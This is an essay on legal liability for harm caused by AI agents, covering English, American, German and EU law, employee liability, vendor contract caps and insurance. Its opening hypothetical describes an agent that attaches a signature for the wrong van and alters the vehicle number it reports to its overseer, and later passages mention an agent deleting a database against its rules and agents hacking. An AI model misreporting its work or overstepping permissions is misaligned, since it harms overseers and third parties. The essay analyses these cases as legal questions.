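In the careless version of the crash, the coordinator approves the list without reading it. In the blameless version, the firm requires a mechanic's signature, has tested the agent on thousands of old tickets and checks a sample of its work every week. The agent attaches a genuine signature for a different van and changes the vehicle number in the summary it shows the coordinator. The coordinator reads everything on the screen, and it all matches. The agent has never made this mistake before, and its developer had no reason to expect it.

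| Possible claim by the bakery | Coordinator careless | Nobody careless |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the hire firm | None | None |
| Employee's negligence | Succeeds, and the firm is vicariously liable | Fails |
| Firm's own negligence | May also succeed, if the agent's permissions were too broad | Fails |
| Non-delegable duty | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Who bears the £40,000 | The hire firm or its insurer | The bakery or its insurer |

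To be blameless, the firm must have done many things right, and a court might still decide that someone should have compared the original documents. In real accidents, someone will often have taken a shortcut that a lawyer can find. So the gap in the law is narrower than the phrase "no vicarious liability for AI" suggests, though finding the shortcut may cost the victim more than a small claim is worth.

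The gap can still affect how much a firm uses agents. If the hire firm closes 5,000 tickets a year, and each has a 1 in 25,000 chance of causing a blameless crash that does £40,000 of harm, strangers bear an expected £8,000 of harm a year. Like Shavell's careful drivers, a firm that takes reasonable care has no financial reason to count that harm when it decides how many tickets to give the agent.

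### How American law differs

American employers are also vicariously liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, that scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer at all. A coordinator who carelessly uses an AI agent to clear the firm's own tickets is clearly acting within that scope.

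Outsiders can also argue apparent authority. If a firm's behavior leads a supplier to reasonably believe that a purchasing manager may place orders, the firm can't refuse an order by revealing that the manager had a secret spending limit. An outsider could argue the same about an AI agent that the firm has allowed to order from its official account. But the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal "agent", which must be a person or company acting for another. To hold the firm to the order, a court would have to extend the rule to programs or treat the AI agent's message as the firm's own.

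The American starting point is close to the English one, but support for changing it is more open. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that legal rules that depend on intent fit AI programs badly, because the programs have no intentions. They say courts should instead judge a program's behavior by an objective standard, such as reasonableness, and hold responsible the people and companies that design, deploy or use it.

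Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care because they replaced a human with an AI. Under that rule, the hire firm would pay for the blameless crash, because a human clerk who attached the wrong signature and misreported the vehicle number would almost certainly have been negligent.

Agents make different mistakes from people, so judging them against a reasonable person may seem unfair to the firm. An agent might cause half as many crashes as a clerk, but if they all look absurd by human standards, every one would count against the firm. However, an employer already pays for each careless act of a clerk who is excellent on average, which makes this less unfair. The firm would also still save money by switching to the safer agent.

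Some American statutes already impose liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the rejecting or recommending of applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claims together.

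The "agent" in that ruling was Workday, a company that can own assets and pay damages, not its software. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case does show that a vendor can share a firm's exposure to liability when it takes over a function that the law regulates. It also shows that applicants may not need to prove intent or negligence if a screening practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect.

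### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes only one defense. A claimant suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. The defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault.

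If the van had crashed in Los Angeles, California's AB 316 would have barred the hire firm from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. That defence would probably have failed anyway in the careless version, and in the blameless version the bakery would still lose because it couldn't prove negligence. AB 316 therefore doesn't create the vicarious liability for AI that the UKJT says is missing in England.

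Federal law remains less settled. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, while experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) likewise finds no clear answer on hacking by agents. Part of the problem is that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who "intentionally" gains access without authorization. A firm whose agent broke into a stranger's system while doing an ordinary task could truthfully say that nobody intended it. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the act is poorly suited to agents, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan).

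### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, argued at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that agents are tools and that whoever directs them is responsible. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. He rejected the idea that agents escape human control, and said that in many incidents where companies had claimed to lose control, the audit trails would show that the agents had followed instructions.

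These remarks indicate what the FTC may investigate, but they aren't law. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that no statute, rule or court decision backs them. Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for keeping logs. That seems too strong a reading of comments at a conference, though a firm that expects an investigation would be wise to keep logs.

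Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a hammer fits when someone told the agent to attack a website. It fits the van hire firm less well, because nobody told the agent to close a ticket for unrepaired brakes. Brinsa makes a similar point about PocketOS, whose agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had. The comparison also leaves unclear who counts as the agent's user, since the coordinator typed the request, the firm granted the permissions, and the vendor decided when the agent would ask for confirmation.

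Ferguson's earlier position was also more protective of developers. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson would hold a provider responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool unlawfully. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The investigation may be of limited help to an injured outsider, because the FTC acts for the public and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

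### Agents the firm never approved

A firm may be liable for harm an employee causes with an AI agent, even if the employee used it without permission. English courts have held employers liable in similar cases where employees disobeyed instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the company had to pay for the resulting accident. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had banned its milkmen from using children as helpers. A milkman took on a 13-year-old boy anyway and injured him by careless driving. The dairy was liable because the boy had been helping with its deliveries.

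The same reasoning should apply to a coordinator who connects a personal AI agent to the firm's maintenance system to get through the backlog, because the coordinator is doing the firm's work, even if by a forbidden method. In the United States, too, the intention to serve the employer would count strongly towards holding the firm liable.

A firm may not have to pay when an employee acts for purely personal reasons. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing his job. By analogy, if a worker used an agent to search the firm's customer list for clients for a private business, the victims could probably claim only against the worker, unless the firm had been careless with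 the data.

A ban on unapproved agents therefore does little to protect a firm from vicarious liability. It helps more when the victim accuses the firm itself of negligence, but only if the firm enforces the ban. Okta's survey suggests that unapproved use is common, so a firm that wrote a policy and never checked whether workers followed it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about violations.

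Unapproved use can even make the victim's claim easier. A worker who gives an untested agent the power to close safety tickets has probably been careless, and the firm must pay for the harm that carelessness causes. If an approved and well-tested agent causes the same crash, the victim may be unable to show that anyone was careless. The firm with better controls therefore pays less, which is a good incentive, but the bakery suffers the same damage either way.

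### The economic case for making employers pay

Alan Sykes set out the economic argument for holding employers liable in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). Many employees are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. If only the employee were liable, the employer would keep the profits of a risky business while strangers bore most of the cost of its accidents. The employer would then spend too little on safety, and the business would grow larger than it should.

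Suppose the van hire firm's coordinator has £5,000 in savings, and a lock that stops the agent from closing brake tickets would cost the firm £200 a year and cut the yearly chance of a £40,000 crash by one percentage point. The lock would prevent an average of £400 in harm a year. But if only the coordinator is liable, the coordinator and the firm can lose at most £5,000 between them, so the lock saves them an average of only £50 a year. Vicarious liability makes the firm liable for the full £40,000, so the lock becomes worth buying.

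Sykes also recognized that the rule often matters less when employees can pay. A worker who faced large claims would demand higher wages or a promise of reimbursement, so the firm would end up paying for the risk anyway. Another advantage of vicarious liability here is that a company can usually bear an unpredictable loss more easily than one employee can.

Its weakness is the hidden-action problem. A coordinator who no longer stands to lose £5,000 in a crash has less reason to read the tickets carefully. Sykes found the effect of vicarious liability uncertain when employers can't observe how careful their employees are, because the firm's extra precautions may not make up for the employee's reduced care.

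His argument applies especially strongly to the AI agent. An agent owns nothing, so it is completely judgment-proof, and making the firm pay can't weaken the agent's fear of being sued because it has none. The firm can also record each of the agent's actions far more easily than it can observe an employee's attention. Yet the UKJT finds no vicarious liability for the agent's own mistakes. Some proposals for strict liability would close that gap, but they would not restore the coordinator's reason to read the tickets. That depends on whether the firm can discipline the coordinator or recover some of the £40,000 from them.

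## When the worker must pay

The bakery hit by the hire firm's van could also sue the coordinator. Vicarious liability makes the employer pay for an employee's wrong, but the employee usually remains liable to the victim too. A careless worker may therefore face three claims: one from the victim for damages, one from the firm to recover what it paid the victim, and one from the firm for damage to its own data or property.

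Victims seldom sue the worker, who usually has far less money than the firm. They have more reason to do so when something such as insolvency or a contract term blocks the claim against the firm. In the English case *Adler v Dickson* (1955), a passenger fell from a ship's gangway, and her ticket excluded any claim against the shipping line. She sued the ship's master and boatswain, and the Court of Appeal held that the exclusion didn't protect them. A software customer whose contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees might likewise try suing the employee whose agent deleted its records. The English rule against recovering purely financial losses would defeat many such claims, and firms can now write contracts that also protect their staff.

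### California: the employer reimburses, up to a point

California gives employees unusually strong protection from paying for accidents at work. Its *Labor Code section 2802*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their job or following the employer's directions. This applies even if the directions were unlawful, unless the employee believed they were unlawful when obeying them. Employees who have to enforce this right can also recover reasonable legal fees.

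If a customer sues an employee over something the employee did as part of the job, the employer must pay for the employee's lawyer. The employer doesn't automatically have to pay when it sues the employee itself (Sarchet, Wiseman and Ostrem, *California Appellate Court Rejects Automatic Attorneys' Fees to an Employee*). An employee can defeat the employer's claim and still have a large legal bill.

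Section 2865, by contrast, makes an employee who is guilty of "a culpable degree of negligence" liable to the employer for the damage, according to the 1937 text in Counsel Stack's *California § 2865* (2026). If "culpable" covered every careless act, the employer could reimburse an employee under the other section and then demand the money back under this one.

Courts have largely avoided that result by treating ordinary mistakes as a cost of running a business and holding employees liable only for more serious carelessness. In *Kerr's Catering v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1962), the California Supreme Court upheld a rule against deducting cash shortages from wages unless the employee had been dishonest or seriously at fault. The state's current wage orders prohibit employers from charging workers for shortages, breakages or lost equipment unless the worker caused the loss through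 dishonesty, a willful act or gross negligence.

The boundary isn't perfectly clear. In *Continental Casualty v. Phoenix Construction* (1956), the same court accepted that an employer held liable for an employee's negligence could recover the money from that employee. An employer could cite that decision after compensating an outsider, and the employee would reply that section 2802 requires the employer to bear ordinary losses from the job.

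The employee may also be able to recover losses from the firm. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025) reproduces section 2800, which requires employers to cover employees' losses caused by the employer's lack of ordinary care. An employee could rely on this if the firm supplied an agent with dangerous default permissions and never mentioned them.

### Germany: the worse the fault, the larger the share

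German courts have developed a system for dividing such losses between employer and employee. Under ordinary German civil law, anyone at fault pays for the full damage, however slight the fault. The courts soften this rule for employees because, as MTH Partner's *Labour law* explains, even the most careful employee makes mistakes, and the employer chooses the equipment and the working environment.

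QZ's *Wann haftet der Qualitätsmanager* (2011) gives the basic rule that the employer bears the whole loss after only the slightest negligence, the employer and employee share it after ordinary negligence, and the employee bears it after gross negligence or intent. According to Universität Potsdam's *Fall innerbetrieblicher Schadensausgleich*, the employer has to prove that the employee was at fault.

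These categories are only a starting point. Lelley and Ahmed (2024) explain that the protection covers all work done for the business, even if it isn't especially dangerous, and that the employee's share also depends on how far the employer contributed to the damage. An employer who demanded faster work or left an agent's permissions too broad may therefore have to bear more of the cost.

Even a grossly negligent employee may not have to pay for all the damage. In a well-known case described on the legal education site juraexamen.info, a cleaner who earned €320 a month at a medical practice tried to silence an alarm on its MRI scanner and pressed the button that shut down the magnet. Repairs cost more than €30,000. In 2010 Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) accepted that she had been grossly negligent but held her liable for only €3,840, a year's pay.

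The cleaner's mistake resembles approving an agent's command without understanding it. One click, on equipment someone else had chosen, caused damage she could never have repaid. But an employee who earns more, or causes a smaller loss, has a weaker case for such a large reduction.

Some German workers have stronger protection. Haufe reports that, since July 2008, the main collective agreement for public employees has made local government staff liable only for intent and gross negligence. A council employee whose ordinary carelessness lets an agent delete records would therefore owe the council nothing, while a private-sector employee might have to pay part of the loss.

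### Training, company rules and works agreements

AI makes it harder to judge how careless an employee has been, because the employee may know exactly what they asked an agent to do but have little idea how it will do it. The preface to the legal treatise *Die Haftung des Arbeitnehmers* (Otto, Schwarze and Krause, 2025) lists autonomous AI among the developments that raise new questions about dividing losses.

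*Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, advises employers on works agreements about AI. A works agreement is a contract between an employer and the works council elected by its staff, and it binds the whole workforce. The guide recommends applying the usual division of losses to AI. It also says that an employer can accuse an employee of breaching a duty only if it first trained them adequately about the specific risks.

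A general warning such as "use AI responsibly" would be almost useless to an employer. If the employer wants to blame an employee for giving an agent too much access, it should have explained which permissions the agent needs and what might happen if the agent gets more.

Gehrmann and colleagues take a harsher view of employees who knowingly ignore company rules. Their example of a serious breach is deliberately entering trade secrets or confidential customer data into a public AI service that trains on them. Such an employee could be dismissed and face a claim for money. They also warn that intentional or grossly negligent breaches can make employees directly liable to outsiders.

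Ranft and Wannöffel's (2026) model agreement, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, would protect employees much more. They wrote it at a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Section 14 excludes employees' liability for harm they cause to the employer or others when using AI for work, unless someone can prove that they acted intentionally, so even a grossly negligent employee would pay nothing.

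The clause is only a template, so it protects nobody until an employer and a works council adopt it. An employer can't waive an injured third party's rights, so for those injuries the clause would probably have to work as a promise by the employer to pay what the employee owes.

The clause may also be unsuited to agents, because Ranft and Wannöffel treat workplace AI solely as an assistant, with a human always making the final decision. An agent that changes 10,000 records overnight doesn't fit that description. The employer might argue that the agreement never covered such use, even though this is the kind of accident the employee has most reason to fear.

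### England: a right to recover that employers rarely use

English law gives employers a much broader right to recover, at least in principle. In January 1949, a driver named Lister reversed his employer's lorry into his father, who worked with him. The father won £1,600 in damages from the company. Its insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking it. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords held that the driver had broken a contractual duty to take care and had to repay the money. By three votes to two, the judges refused to read into his contract a promise that the employer's insurance would protect him.

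The ruling alarmed unions, and the government appointed a committee to study it. The committee's report, *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (Ministry of Labour and National Service, 1959), found that employers and insurers had very rarely used this right. Employers expect occasional ordinary carelessness and don't think it fair to charge the employee for it. After serious misconduct, an employer has "probably got rid of his employee" and sees little point in pursuing them for money as well. Regularly suing staff would also damage relations with the rest of the workforce.

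Employees often couldn't pay. The committee described a crane driver whom a court ordered in 1953 to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would take more than nine years. In another case, an employer sued a driver over damages of more than £9,000, but was really trying to get the money from the driver's own insurer.

Under a "gentleman's agreement" described in RPC's *General liability newsletter* (2018), employers' liability insurers also promised not to sue a worker who had injured or killed a colleague, unless there was evidence of collusion or willful misconduct. That promise wouldn't protect a worker whose agent deletes a database or sends a payment to the wrong account, because no colleague is physically hurt. The worker then has to hope that the insurer's policy rules out a claim, or that the insurer doesn't think one is worthwhile.

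*Lister* remains good law, according to a March 2026 update to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice* (2018). RPC says employers can also claim for damage to their own property, and can recover part of a loss even when they were mostly to blame for the accident. The firm recommends such claims only in suitable cases, such as when an employee sues over an accident they overwhelmingly caused by ignoring their training.

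In the employment tribunal case *Andrew Duffus v Ingenious Power Engineering* (2026), a driver's contract allowed his employer to deduct losses caused by his carelessness from his wages. While positioning his lorry to lift a large cable drum, Duffus hit an excavator and punctured the lorry's fuel tank. The employer charged him half the cost of towing and repairs, and eventually took £1,378.75 from his pay.

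The tribunal ordered the employer to return the money. It found that the employer had decided to charge Duffus before investigating, to avoid an insurance claim that might raise its premiums. It also found that Duffus hadn't been negligent. His employer had sent him to do an unfamiliar job without training or a plan for the lift, and even a competent driver might have made the same mistake in the chaos.

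The decision doesn't bind other tribunals and didn't involve AI, but its reasoning could easily apply to an employee whose firm supplied an unfamiliar agent and no instructions. To use a deduction clause, the firm would have to show that the employee fell below the standard of a competent person in that situation, not just that there was damage.

### One breach of policy under three legal systems

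Suppose an employee in a purchasing department earns $60,000 a year. Company policy lets agents read supplier records but not change them. The employee gives an agent permission to edit the records so that it can correct old addresses overnight. The agent also overwrites some bank details, and the firm loses $100,000 in payments it can't get back.

In California, the firm would have to show that the employee's negligence was "culpable". The employee's mistake looks ordinary if the policy was buried on an internal website and half the department ignored it with their manager's knowledge. The firm has a better case if the employee clicked through a warning that the agent could alter payment details. It could then sue for up to the full $100,000, though few people on that salary could pay it.

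A German court would consider the same facts but could choose a figure in between. If it found ordinary negligence and set the employee's share at 20%, the employee would owe $20,000. If it found gross negligence, the employee might owe everything, though the court could reduce the amount because of their income. The argument for a reduction is weaker here than in the cleaner's case, because the damage she caused was at least eight times her yearly pay and this damage is less than twice the employee's.

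Under Germany's usual rules for employees, intent has to extend to the damage itself, not just to breaking a rule. This employee knowingly broke the access rule but wanted correct addresses. The Bochum clause is less clear, because its exception refers only to "intentional conduct", and the employee did intentionally change the permissions. A firm that adopted the clause would be wise to specify, before an accident, whether the exception requires intent to cause the damage.

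In England, the firm could in principle claim the whole $100,000 from the worker for ordinary negligence, because the rule in *Lister* doesn't distinguish between degrees of negligence. But the firm would more likely start disciplinary proceedings.

| Legal system | If the policy was unclear and nobody trained the employee | If the employee knew the rule and ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably nothing | Up to $100,000 if a court finds culpable negligence |
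| Germany, usual rules | Probably nothing | A share of the loss, or possibly all of it after gross negligence |
| Germany, with the Bochum clause | Nothing | Nothing, unless the firm proves intent |
| England | Nothing without negligence; otherwise up to $100,000 in principle | Up to $100,000 in principle, though the firm would rarely claim it |

In all three places, a clear policy and good training make an accident less likely and make it easier for the firm to recover money from the employee if one happens. A firm that skips both may save money at first, but it loses much of its ability to blame anyone else for an accident.

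### Losing a job without owing damages

The rules that protect an employee's savings don't necessarily protect their job. In California, for example, most employees work "at will", so a firm can usually dismiss someone for a single ordinary mistake even though it couldn't make them pay for the damage. German employers generally need a good reason and often have to give a warning first. In England, employees with two years' service can challenge an unfair dismissal.

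Several people have lost jobs after using AI carelessly:

- In 2025, a law firm in Utah dismissed an unlicensed clerk who had used ChatGPT to draft a court filing that cited a non-existent case. The firm had no AI policy at the time.
- The same year, the law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner who had used ChatGPT, against the firm's policy, in a case for the Chicago Housing Authority. The resulting filing also cited a non-existent case.
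- In early 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. The reporter, who said he had been working while ill, reportedly lost his job.

These cases involve false text, not agents that deleted data or moved money. They became public partly because a court or a reader could see the error and somebody's name was on the document. A firm can dismiss an employee over a deleted database without telling outsiders. The cases therefore show that dismissal is a real risk, but not how often it follows an agent's mistake.

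In the Utah case, *Garner v. Kadince*, the lawyer who signed the filing had to pay the other side's legal fees for responding to it, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. The clerk who had used the AI paid no fine but lost their job, which may well have been the larger loss.

Dismissal can easily cost the employee more than a court would have ordered them to pay. If the purchasing employee spends six months finding another job, they lose $30,000 in pay. A new employer may also offer less, particularly if it hears why the last job ended. Damages would move part of the firm's loss onto the employee, but dismissal replaces none of the missing $100,000 and adds the employee's lost pay to the total.

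A firm may also dismiss an employee because it needs someone to blame, as in the "moral crumple zone". The $30,000 loss is the same whether the employee ignored a clear warning or did not know what the agent could do.

### Lawyers who pay the fine themselves

Lawyers have a personal duty to the court as well as duties to their clients and employers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. A judge can fine a lawyer who has not done so, even if no client lost money. The lawyer cannot excuse the failure by saying that an AI wrote the filing, because the rule requires the lawyer to check it.

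Two federal appeals courts imposed such penalties in early 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she used AI to prepare a brief that contained 21 made-up quotations or serious misstatements. The judges indicated that a more candid response would probably have brought a lighter penalty. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. The lawyers had refused to explain how they prepared the briefs, so AI's role in that case is less certain.

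State courts do the same. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, for briefs full of quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the opposing side's request for legal fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations.

It isn't always the individual who pays. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, and judges have divided the blame quite differently:

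| Case | Who used the AI | Who had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | A lawyer, using his firm's own AI tool | The lawyer, $3,000; two colleagues who had signed without checking, $1,000 each |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | A lawyer, who passed an AI-assisted outline to colleagues | Two law firms, about $31,100 together; no individual lawyer |

The colleagues in *Wadsworth* resemble a worker who approves an agent's proposal without reading it. They hadn't written the false citations, but by signing they told the court that they stood behind them. The judge also removed from the case the lawyer who had used the tool. In *Lacey*, the colleagues who received the outline didn't know that AI had produced it, and the official handling the dispute declined to punish any individual.

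Court orders also don't show who ultimately paid each fine. A firm might reimburse a young lawyer it had pressed to work faster, or it might refuse and dismiss them. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is harder to pass on, because the order names the lawyer and future clients can easily find it.

Personal fines haven't stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The fine made headlines around the world, yet courts were still finding invented cases three years later. Fines may still have prevented many more such citations, since nobody knows how many lawyers now check every citation because of *Mata*. But a personal penalty does little to deter someone who wrongly believes that the citations are real.

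### A small share of the loss, but a large bill for one person

The share of a loss that an ordinary employee bears probably depends more on how their employer reacts than on the law of damages. Suppose the purchasing employee thinks a $100,000 failure would bring a 30% chance of being dismissed, at a cost to them of $30,000, and a 5% chance of having to pay the firm $20,000. On average, a failure would cost them $9,000 through dismissal and $1,000 in damages. Dismissal raises the average total loss to $109,000, so the employee's $10,000 is a share of about 9%. That is close to the worker's 10% share in the customer records example, so the $60 check still wouldn't be worthwhile for the employee.

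Averages can understate how bad the outcome is for an employee who gets caught. Losing $30,000 could force an employee to borrow or move house, while a $100,000 loss is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million. An employee who thinks about such a personal loss may check more carefully than the average suggests, but one who has never heard of a colleague losing a job over an agent may not think about it.

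## What vendors and insurers pay

A firm that can't or won't recover a loss from the worker can seek the money from the agent's vendors or from its own insurer. The vendors' standard contracts usually leave the firm with most of a large loss. Insurance can pay far more, but many policies predate office agents, and it is often unclear whether a policy covers what an agent did.

### What the standard contracts allow

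Vendors generally make the customer responsible for an agent's actions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, is responsible for what it does, and must supervise it in a way that suits the task. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output. The AWS *Customer Agreement* goes further, making customers responsible even for activity that nobody authorized, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement.

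Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* has the strictest term for agents. Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database, and now calls it Grok Build. Under the agreement, a business customer that lets the agent run code without confirmation assumes all the risks of doing so, including outages and lost data. The customer is also responsible for keeping backups.

Vendors make customers few promises. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't guarantee that their output is accurate. Anysphere does promise that its product will perform substantially as its documentation describes. A customer could rely on that promise if, for example, the agent deleted files without asking first, contrary to its documentation.

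Even a customer that proves a breach can't recover every kind of loss. Anthropic and Anysphere both exclude lost profits and lost data, which often make up most of the cost of an agent's mistake to a firm. Anysphere's overall cap on liability doesn't apply if it was grossly negligent, but its separate exclusion for lost data has no such exception. Anysphere could therefore argue that it owes nothing for a deleted database, even if it was grossly negligent, though a court might refuse to enforce the exclusion in that case.

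Vendors also offer an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the customer when someone else sues. The ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Anysphere and AWS cover intellectual property claims, such as a complaint that an agent's code copies another company's program. They don't cover a claim by someone outside the company whose records the agent deleted. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer switched off relevant safety features, and gives none for beta products.

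Sometimes the customer has to reimburse the vendor. If a stranger harmed by a firm's agent sues AWS because the agent ran on its servers, the firm must pay AWS's legal costs and any damages. AWS's cap on liability doesn't apply to this duty, so the firm can owe AWS far more than AWS could owe the firm. Anthropic asks for reimbursement in fewer cases, mainly when the claim concerns the customer's data or a use that broke Anthropic's rules.

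### A $1 million loss and a $50,000 cap

Suppose an agent's mistake costs a firm $1 million, and the firm paid the vendor $50,000 over the previous 12 months. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the vendor owes at most $50,000 and the firm bears at least $950,000 of the loss.

Some liability caps are lower. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta products to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. For customers without a business agreement, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* set the limit at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. AWS counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss, so a customer with a large total bill may still have a small cap.

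| Terms, if the firm paid this vendor $50,000 over the year | Most the vendor would pay | Least the firm would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary products | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Anthropic, beta products | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Anysphere, business agreement | $50,000, unless grossly negligent | $950,000 |
| Anysphere, standard terms, with even monthly fees | $25,000 | $975,000 |
| AWS, if a tenth of the fees went on the service at fault | $5,000 | $995,000 |

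The firm may well get less than these amounts. If $960,000 of its loss is lost profits and data that the contract excludes, it can claim only the remaining $40,000. It must also show that the vendor did something wrong, and a lawyer might charge more than $40,000 to argue the case. A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm that clicks "accept" usually can't.

Using several vendors doesn't help a firm much, because each can blame another for the failure, and the firm may have no contract with the company that trained the model. Anysphere's disclaimer of warranties also protects its "Key Technology Providers", the companies that supply its AI models and cloud hosting.

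### Control over access and control over behavior

Vendors have a reasonable case for these terms. The customer knows what its records are worth, chooses which ones an agent can reach, and can keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. A vendor may sell the same $50,000 service to a florist and a hospital without knowing what either would lose if the service failed. If the vendor had to cover every loss in full, it would probably charge everyone more, and the florist would help pay for the hospital's risk.

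Customers can answer that they don't control how the model behaves. The vendor trains it, decides when the agent asks for confirmation, and can replace the model with one that makes different mistakes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Drexel University law professor Anat Lior says leading AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility. She says companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share of the responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer in England is more likely to be liable the less human input its system needs.

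Liability caps can create moral hazard for vendors too. Suppose a preview screen would cost a vendor $40 a year per customer and cut each customer's yearly chance of a $1 million loss by 1 in 10,000. The screen would prevent an average of $100 in losses a year, but with a $50,000 cap it would save the vendor at most $5 a year. The vendor would have a reason to build it only if failures also hurt the vendor in other ways. If bad publicity from each failure cost it $500,000 in sales, the saving would rise to up to $55 and the screen would be worth building.

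The stronger argument depends on what went wrong. A firm that gave an agent permission to delete its only copy of a database could easily have avoided the loss. But if the agent got around a restriction that the vendor had advertised, the vendor was much better placed to prevent the loss. The standard liability caps mostly treat these cases alike, which is hard to justify by saying that customers control access.

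An outsider can sue the vendor for the full loss because they never agreed to the cap. In the United States, though, they would probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes software, including AI, a product for which its maker is strictly liable, so some injured people won't have to prove that a vendor was careless. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), by an Austrian who builds his own software, compares an app seller's position to a kettle manufacturer's.

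The claimant still has to show that the product was defective, meaning it wasn't as safe as people were entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Both can be hard to prove about an AI model. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes wider duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that favor claimants. For example, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely.

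A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the maker, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, even if another company trained the model. Makers can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while they still control the software. They can't use a contract to exclude or cap this liability.

These rules do little for a firm that has lost money, because only people can claim, not companies. The rules cover death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. According to the law firm Covington (2025), property damage of any amount qualifies. The rules don't cover property used only for work, data used for work, or financial loss alone.

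If the van crash had happened in an EU country under the new rules, a passer-by with a broken leg could claim against the agent's vendor, provided the agent was defective. The bakery couldn't, because it is a business and because it used its ovens only for work. A family whose personal agent deleted their photos might have a claim, but a car rental company that lost its bookings wouldn't. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses from its AI agent, and the directive doesn't change that, because their losses are financial.

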